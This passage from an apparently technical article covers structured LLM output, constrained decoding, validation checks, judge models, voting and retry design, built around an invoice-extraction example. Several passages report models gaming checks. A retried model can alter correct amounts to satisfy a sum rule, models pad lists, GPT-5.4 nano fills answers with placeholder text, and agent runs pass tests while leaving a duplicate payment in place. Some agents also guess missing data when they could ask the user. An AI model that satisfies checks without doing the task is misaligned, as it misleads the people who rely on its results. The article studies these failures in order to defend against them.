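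Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, analysed this difference for grammars in general. Resending until valid is a form of rejection sampling, and it gives exactly the model's own probabilities restricted to valid outputs. To get the same result token by token, the software would need to choose the next token *t* with probability proportional to

*p*(*t*) × *c*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for the token and *c*(*t*) is the chance that an unconstrained continuation after *t* ends up valid. In the hryvnia example, *c* is 0.1 for U and 1 for E. Masking in effect sets *c* to 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid output, however unlikely that is. Calculating the true value is intractable, since it would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

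When Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model often started with 0, which the grammar permitted, and from there it could only write 00000.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. The grammar permits 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, so rejection sampling returns 00000 one time in 17, while masking returns it half the time.

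Several methods reduce the distortion. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts as ordinary masking and lowers its estimate of *c* each time a sample hits a dead end, so it approaches the right probabilities over many samples. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses rejection sampling for every output, which keeps the probabilities exact from the start but means some attempts are rejected. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate *c* from the state of the parser. Their method takes at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary masking, while Park and colleagues' took up to 20 times as long.

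A retry loop is as exact as rejection sampling only if it resends the same request, because adding an error message changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities. Matching the model's probabilities also helps only to the extent that the model is right. In the hryvnia example, exact sampling still returns a wrong currency every time.

The difference between the modes can be small. In Li's restaurant orders, for instance, enforcement changed the share of correct orders by less than five percentage points for every model.

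### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Format rules affect which of the model's possible answers is kept. They might also make the answers themselves worse, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2024.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They found that format rules hurt reasoning, and stricter rules generally hurt it more. But on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

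Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it generated the answer before any of the reasoning.

Tam and colleagues did not think parsing errors were the main cause of the worse results with JSON. On the last-letter task, only 0.15% of Llama's JSON answers failed to parse, but the model still did far worse than with free text. Parsing mattered more in other cases. For example, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to a set of school mathematics problems failed to parse.

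The reply came from .txt, the company that makes Outlines. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks with Llama 3 8B, using a prompt that showed the expected JSON with the reasoning first. The model scored 78% with enforcement and 77% without it on the mathematics problems, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking swapped objects. Both last-letters scores came from the same JSON prompt. Free text scored at most 66% on that task, or 68% when Kurt enforced its layout.

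The gains from enforcement are small. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. But the reruns suggest that much of the original loss came from poor prompts.

Newer studies find that the effect depends heavily on the model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing in four formats. On the reasoning tasks, the six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from asking for a format. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

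Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when asked for a format. But with enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano scored only 29.5% on the mathematics problems, while its predecessor scored 86.7% with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 nano filled the answer element with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working the problem out. An XML validator would accept that text, so no retry would follow. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON.

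In the tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy more than merely asking for JSON did. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss 20B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. An early score of 27.2% for Qwen turned out to be caused by a token limit that cut off its reasoning, not by the format.

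Truncation also helps explain seemingly contradictory results. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems when it had to write JSON, while Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan's schema required a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach, and worked steps with verification. Lee and colleagues' schemas had only a reasoning field and an answer. Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to outputs that ran out of tokens. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same details, so the extra detail alone lowered accuracy much less.

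Truncation doesn't explain the whole loss, because GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget. Fan argues that a model can manage the format and the problem at once if it has ability to spare, but not if it is near its limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing on these problems, but the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of 7 problems out of 133.

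Both studies found that letting the model reason first recovers most of the loss. Fan had models solve each problem in free text and then rewrite the solution as JSON:

| Model | Free text | JSON from the start | Free text, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

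In Lee and colleagues' version, the first call produces a free-text answer and a second call reformats it. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer improved 43 and worsened 11. At the other extreme, a model forced to make a function call in practice writes only the arguments. GPT-4o mini scored 10% in that mode, compared with 60% in free text.

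Much of an invoice record is copied from the invoice, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. But a field such as a tax category or a payment deadline counted in working days needs some reasoning, and a developer can put a short reasoning field before it in the schema. Anthropic's API puts optional fields last, so the reasoning field must be required there.

Using two calls also makes retries safer. If the first call works out the values in prose and the second only writes them as JSON, a validation failure means retrying only the second call. The retry doesn't recompute the values, so a record that passes after a retry should be about as accurate as one that passes the first time. The second call can still copy something wrongly, and Tam and colleagues saw slightly lower scores from this with Llama 3 8B.

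In Ray's results, enforcement without this separation raised a weak model's validity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs that were both valid and correct stayed about the same, at 12.0% before and 11.0% after. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so enforcement had turned nearly all the visible failures into silent errors.

### Scoring only the valid outputs

These effects can distort published accuracy figures, because studies treat invalid outputs differently. The invented invoice example gives three scores for one model:

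| Scoring rule | Right records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs count as wrong | 855 of 1,000 | 85.5% |
| Invalid outputs don't count | 855 of 900 | 95.0% |
| Retry until valid, up to a limit | 924 of 1,000 | 92.4% |

Suppose a rival model always produces valid records and gets 90% of them right. It scores higher if invalid outputs count as wrong and lower under the other two rules. Leaving out invalid outputs favours a model that breaks the format on difficult invoices, because those invoices are dropped from its test. Ferguson and colleagues avoid this by giving invalid outputs no credit for any field, but their score then mixes formatting errors with reading errors.

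Santos, Queiroz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection*, did not retry when an answer was malformed. They gave two small Gemma 4 models 2,000 simulated images of radio signals, half of which contained a fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves lasting a few milliseconds. The model had to return a JSON object with the probability of a burst. The program could retry after a timeout or a memory failure, but if the JSON was malformed or the probability was missing, it kept the raw reply and flagged it.

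They did not repeat calls, because doing so would measure the effect of selecting among responses along with the model's first decision. They applied the same rule when a model's label contradicted its probability, and flagged the sample without asking again. They scored all 2,000 samples and discarded none, so the rule didn't change the result, but readers can be sure that retries didn't inflate it.

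Retries are harder to justify when a test measures probabilities. Abaskohi and colleagues' benchmark of dice rolls and other random processes allowed up to five retries when a reply was unusable. If a model is more likely to break the format when it is about to give certain values, those values will be too rare among the usable replies, for the same reason that USD's share fell in the hryvnia example. The effect is probably negligible for the large models, which rarely needed a retry on most of the problems. It could matter for Llama 3.2 1B, which needed one in most of its calls on real-world problems.

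Retrying during an evaluation is reasonable if the finished product will retry in the same way, with the same limit and error messages. The score then measures the whole product, and comparing it with the first-attempt score shows how much retrying contributed.

The parser also affects the score. Kurt rescored Llama 3 8B's recorded free-text answers to one version of the last-letter task without running the model again. A strict pattern found the right answer in 35% of them. The second LLM that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers found it in 57%, and a slightly looser set of patterns, which accepted answers such as "AAA R" for AAAR, found it in 61%.

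## Checks on meaning, and what to do when they fail

Schema validation accepts a total of €551.00 on an invoice for €515.00, so a program that pays invoices also needs other checks. These range from a line of arithmetic, which takes almost no time, to a person reading the invoice. A program should run the fastest checks first, because a second model doesn't need to check a record that has already failed on arithmetic.

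In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) at Apple train agents on simulated apps, for which a model writes the replies that a real app would send. Code first checks each request for missing or mistyped arguments and returns an error without calling the model if it finds any. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, and code checks it against a schema. If the reply passes, the same model checks its meaning, for example whether a shopping cart still lists an item that the agent has removed. If either check on the reply fails, the model tries again with the errors included in its input. The simulation fails after a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts.

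### Arithmetic and plausibility

The sum rule from the earlier sections catches a misread amount but not a wrong date. Limits on single values catch a few more errors, such as an invoice dated next year or an amount fifty times the supplier's usual.

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) apply rules of this kind to scientific data in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*. Their pipeline reads new papers on perovskite solar cells and extracts each device's materials and measurements. Constrained decoding enforces the field names and types. Code then converts all units to a standard form, flags quantities with the wrong dimensions, and removes devices that exceed the Shockley–Queisser limit, the theoretical maximum for such cells. This last check would catch an efficiency of 26.2% extracted as 262%, but not one extracted as 22.6%.

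The three best models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, agreed with the reference data on more than 90% of the values they extracted from 20 papers describing 101 cells. That score doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the physical rules and how much from the models. Shabih and colleagues favoured correct values over complete coverage, so the database omits some devices and fields.

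Rules like these take microseconds to run, but their main drawback is that they reject some correct records. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Stripe, and used code to check the result of each task. They estimate that these checks wrongly rejected 2.1% of all attempts before the team corrected them. One check rejected a message that postponed a software release because it contained the words "deploy tonight". The sum rule likewise rejects a correct invoice that adds tax below the line items. Developers can find most of these faulty rules by running them on a few hundred records they know are correct.

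### Looking up identifiers

If the developer adds a supplier number and a purchase order number to the invoice record, a database query can check whether both exist, whether the order belongs to that supplier, and whether the company has already paid the invoice. The program can also compare every amount on the invoice with the order, such as €480.00 for copier paper and €35.00 for delivery. The query takes a few milliseconds, but someone has to keep the database up to date, and an invoice for electricity or from a new supplier may have no matching order.

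A lookup can't catch an identifier that exists but belongs to something else. If the company also buys from a firm called Marsh & Son, the model can return that firm's number and the query will succeed. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collects errors that agents made while using software. In the customer-service tasks, 17 of the 18 errors with a known fix affected the wrong entity, such as the wrong phone line. When an agent switched on roaming for the wrong line, the software returned a success message. The collection doesn't show how common these errors are, because the researchers chose the cases. For the invoice, the program can reduce the risk by requiring the supplier's number, name and address to match the same row of the database.

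### Matching quotations

The model can also return evidence for each value, in the form of the words it took the value from:

```json
"date": {
  "value": "2026-03-14",
  "quote": "Invoice date: 14 March 2026"
}
```

Code searches the invoice's text for the quotation, then compares the value with the quotation. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks. It should reject an empty quotation, because Python counts an empty string as part of every string.

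Current models sometimes misquote their sources. In *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, write analysis problems in fields such as finance and law from public documents. Code compares every quotation in an agent's output with the sources. About 6% of the outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that did not appear there word for word, and the system rejected them and repeated the step.

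Those are rates per output, and one output can contain many quotations. A finished problem relies on 13 of them on average. If a typical output had that many, a 6% failure rate would mean about one quotation in 200 was wrong. Some failures may also be harmless punctuation changes, since the test requires an exact match.

A genuine quotation may not support the value. If the model gives 13 April 2026 as the invoice date and quotes "Payment due: 13 April 2026", both the search and the comparison succeed. Chen and colleagues use an agent to check separately whether each quotation refers to the right company, period and unit. Scanned invoices add another source of error, because the program searches the output of character-recognition software. If that software read 515 as 551, the quotation will match the incorrect text.

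Three coded checks together do well on the five faulty records from the earlier section on wrong values. The table assumes that the purchase order is itemised and that each line item's quotation must contain both the description and the amount.

| Error in the record | Sum rule | Purchase order | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date given as 2026-03-19 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Invented "Handling" line at 0.00 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
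| No line for delivery | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Total of 551.00 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Amounts of the two items swapped | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Quotations can't reveal an omission, because the model gives no quotation for a value it left out. They also lengthen the output, perhaps doubling it for a record this short.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that checks whether the invoice supports the finished record. Unlike the coded checks, it can detect that a quoted date is the payment deadline. For the invoice, it might read 3,000 tokens and write 100, so it costs no more than the extraction.

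Yang and colleagues measured how often such judges agree with people. They used the majority of three separate verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro on each question. Human reviewers then examined a sample of attempts.

| What the judge assessed | One verdict agreed with people | Majority of three agreed | Bad attempts the majority passed | Good attempts the majority failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the stored data | 97.5% | 97.5% | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
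| Final reply to the user | 93% | 92% | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Obedience to instructions | 100% | 100% | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

Although agreement was 92%, the judge passed 6 of the 38 bad replies, or 16%. If a judge with these error rates reviewed 1,000 invoice records, 50 of them wrong, it would catch about 42 of the wrong records, miss 8, and reject about 31 correct ones. The sample is small and the task differs, so the real numbers for invoices could be quite different.

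Majority voting didn't help because the judge's three verdicts differed in only 17 of 400 checks, so when the judge was wrong, it was usually wrong all three times. Other studies found small gains. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three rounds of judging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds were no better overall than three. Combining different models seems to help more than repeating one. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote of three models labelling harmful election posts generally agreed better with human labels, particularly when the models came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three.

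The information given to the judge also matters. In Chen and colleagues' system, one agent writes a reference analysis, and a second agent derives its own answers from the same evidence without seeing that analysis. A third agent compares the two. This method exposed 133 defects, and the researchers then tested whether simple inspection would have found them. One inspector looked for errors in the finished analysis with the evidence at hand, and another reviewed its report. Together they identified 57% of the defects, came close on 11%, and missed 32%.

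The misses were concentrated in analyses that looked right when read on their own. In 28 cases the analysis was consistent, but the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer. The inspectors missed 16 of these cases and 42 defects in all. The experiment included only defects that independent reproduction had found, 133 in total, so it can't show how many reproduction missed.

For the invoice, this suggests asking the second model to extract the date and total without showing it the first record, then comparing the two results in code. A model shown "2026-03-19" next to a smudged 14 may accept the date, while a model that hasn't seen that date may not read the smudge as a 19. This check requires a second extraction.

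### Agreement among independent samples

With more than two extractions, the program can take a vote. Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete their puzzle of just over a million moves without an error. At each step, the program sampled answers until one led every other by *k* votes.

To see how well this works, let *p* be the chance that one sample is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. It contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

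*p*^(*j* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*

Now swap every vote in that sequence. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*, and its probability is

*p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j* + *k*)

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *j* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so the right answer is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

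*P*(right) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If the model reads an invoice's total correctly with probability *p* = 0.9 and *k* is 3, the vote is right with probability *P* = 0.729/0.730, or 99.86%. The error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 730. The vote takes *k*(2*P* − 1)/(2*p* − 1) extractions on average, which is about 3.7 here.

In a long chain of steps, a small change in *k* greatly affects the chance of finishing without an error. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per sample, a lead of two votes leaves about one error in a million steps, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has only a 35% chance of finishing without one. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises that chance to 99.9%.

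Answers have to match exactly to count as the same vote. Two correct invoice records may describe the same item as "Copier paper" and "Copier paper A4", so the program should convert dates, amounts and currencies to a standard form and then vote on each one separately.

### When samples share their errors

The formula requires samples to be independent and the right answer to be the more likely one every time. Software engineers once hoped that teams writing the same program separately would be similarly independent, so their mistakes would rarely coincide and a vote among the programs would hide them.

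Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with students at two universities. The students wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program ran on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, even though the programmers had never worked together.

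Samples from one model have far more in common than those students did, since they come from the same weights and usually the same prompt. In Meyerson and colleagues' run, one step took 18 votes, more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In sampled wrong answers, the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct move eventually won the vote, but they warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

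On invoices, voting can lose its whole benefit when samples share the same errors. Suppose that 95 of every 100 invoices are clean and the model reads each one correctly 99% of the time. The other five have a smudged figure that it misreads 70% of the time, always in the same way. With *k* at 3, the vote is almost always right on the clean invoices but wrong on 93% of the smudged ones. It gets 4.6% of all invoices wrong, slightly more than the 4.5% from a single sample. Using the average accuracy of 95.6%, the formula predicts only about one wrong result in 10,000.

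Disagreement between samples is still a useful warning. In the same example, the first three samples differ on 63% of the smudged invoices and 3% of the clean ones. If the program sends every disagreement to a person instead of taking more votes, the person reads about six invoices in 100, and the share of wrong results falls to 1.7%. The remaining errors are smudged invoices that the model misread the same way three times. Rewording the prompt, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, or using models from different companies may make the samples disagree on some of these.

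### Human audit

In the running example, having a person check every invoice costs about €1 per invoice, a hundred times the price of a model call. Checking a random sample is cheaper, but it leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. Sampling estimates how many wrong records get past the other checks, so the sample must include records that passed all of them.

If a person checks 200 of the 10,000 invoices a company processes each month and finds ten errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. About 490 of the other 9,800 records would probably be wrong. At €20 each, those errors would cost far more than the €200 audit, which would justify adding another automated check or finding out which suppliers the errors come from.

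People make mistakes too. Thirteen specialists labelled solar-cell papers for Shabih and colleagues' test data, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. Two finance reviewers independently checked 186 of Chen and colleagues' problems. One flagged 14 and the other flagged 5, with 4 in common, and a second look confirmed 12 of the 15 flagged problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared reviewers' decisions with experts' on two content policies. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single reviewer, and a majority vote of three models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer.

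Models can reduce how much the person has to read. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each reviewed 50 of the finance problems, and both flagged all five that the human reviewers had flagged. They also raised nine and seven false alarms, respectively, so an expert who read only the flagged problems would have read 14 or 12 instead of 50. This works only if the models miss nothing, and five problems are too few to establish that.

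### Whether to retry after a failed check

When a record fails a check on meaning, the model has to change the facts and not just their format, and it may change the wrong one. Suppose a record has a total of 551.00, an item of 480.00 and a delivery charge of 35.00, and the retry message reads "The total must equal the sum of the line items." The model can correct the total to 515.00, but it can also raise the delivery charge to 71.00, and the record then passes with two wrong amounts. If the printed invoice adds €103.00 of tax, a record with the printed total of €618.00 is right but fails the check, and the model can satisfy the rule by lowering the total to a false 515.00. Barali and Paudel's models similarly padded lists to reach a minimum length.

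A safer message reports the disagreement and sends the model back to the source:

```
The line items add up to 515.00, but the total is 551.00.
Copy every amount again from the invoice, with the words around it.
If the printed amounts themselves disagree, keep them as printed
and set status to "needs_clarification".
```

The program should then run every check again, including the quotations, because the retry may have changed fields that were right before.

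Repeated retries also weaken the check. Suppose the judge that passes 16% of wrong records is checking output from an invoice so blurred that the model misreads it differently each time. With a single attempt, a wrong record gets through 16% of the time. With three retries, the judge checks up to four wrong records, and if its verdicts are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The retry limit for meaning should therefore be lower than the one for format, and a single retry is often enough.

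Chen and colleagues set such limits. When the two independent analyses differ, an agent decides whether the reference or the reproduction is wrong before anything changes. The system tries to repair the same conflict at most twice, then drops the problem. A payment program can't drop an invoice, but it can stop retrying and pass the invoice on.

| What failed | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
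| A quotation is not in the invoice | The model altered or invented text | One retry that names the field, then a person |
| Items and total disagree | A misread amount, or tax below the items | One retry that asks for all amounts again, then a person |
| Two purchase orders fit the invoice | Only the buyer knows which one applies | Ask the user |
| Samples disagree on the date | A smudged scan | A person |
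| The bank account differs from the company's records | A change of bank, or fraud | Fail closed until someone has confirmed it with the supplier |
| The judge or database does not respond | An outage | Fail closed and run the check again later |

When a missing fact is in no document, the model should ask the user, but models often guess instead. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a bakery worker asks an agent to record a customer's extra order of bread rolls and croissants but doesn't give the quantities. With one version of the surrounding software, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the quantities and recorded the 6 rolls and 24 croissants the customer wanted. With another version, it recorded one of each.

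That task also came with instructions on how the agent should work. In a separate group of 100 tasks, which withheld information but had no such instructions, 29.5% of attempts ended without any reply from the user. Of those attempts, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those with a reply. Part of the difference may be because the better models also asked more often. A program can make the question compulsory by stopping whenever a field such as the purchase order is null.

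To fail closed, the program has to treat a check that didn't run like one that failed. This function allows a payment only if every check returns a clear yes:

```python
def may_pay(record, checks):
    if not checks:
        return False
    for check in checks:
        try:
            if check(record) is not True:
                return False
        except Exception:
            return False
    return True
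```

The first two lines matter because a faulty configuration file could leave the list of checks empty, and the loop alone would then approve every invoice. For a search index, a developer might reasonably do the opposite and let records through while the judge is down.

### Actions that must not run twice

Paying the €515.00 invoice twice is a far more expensive mistake than generating its record twice, which costs a few cents. The risk of paying twice is greatest when the payment request reaches the bank but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The program can't tell whether the payment went through, and a loop that treats the missing reply as a failure will send the payment again. A scheduler will also repeat the payment if it restarts the whole job because a later step, such as filing the invoice, failed.

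The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a label that identifies the payment and stays the same on every attempt. The receiving system stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The key has to come from facts that a retry can't change, such as the company's own number for the supplier and the confirmed invoice number. A key generated at random for each attempt gives no protection, and neither does one built from the model's text, since "Marsh & Sons" may come back as "Marsh and Sons". If the receiving system doesn't support keys, the program should record each payment before sending it and, after a lost reply, look up the payment's status before trying again.

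Models are poor at recovering from errors. Dokme and colleagues took 129 errors that agents had made and let 12 models continue from the moment after each one. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, finished the task and did no other damage. In tasks with a user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a written repair plan. The 12 models averaged 2% and 5%. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or where, made almost no difference to most of them.

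Some of these errors could not be fixed, so the rates understate how well the models could repair the others. On errors with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries in two of the three test environments when it had a plan. Without a plan, nine of the 12 models corrected none of these errors.

Runs could also pass the task's own test without fixing the original error. In one environment, 40 of the 84 continued runs that passed left the error in place, such as a duplicate payment. Deleted records were especially hard to recover. Even with a plan, models restored them in only 2 of 60 runs.

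Dokme and colleagues also went through 30 recorded runs state by state to find when each error became impossible to correct. In 14 runs, the error could still be corrected at the end. In all nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, the faulty action itself made the error impossible to correct, so only a check before that action could have helped.
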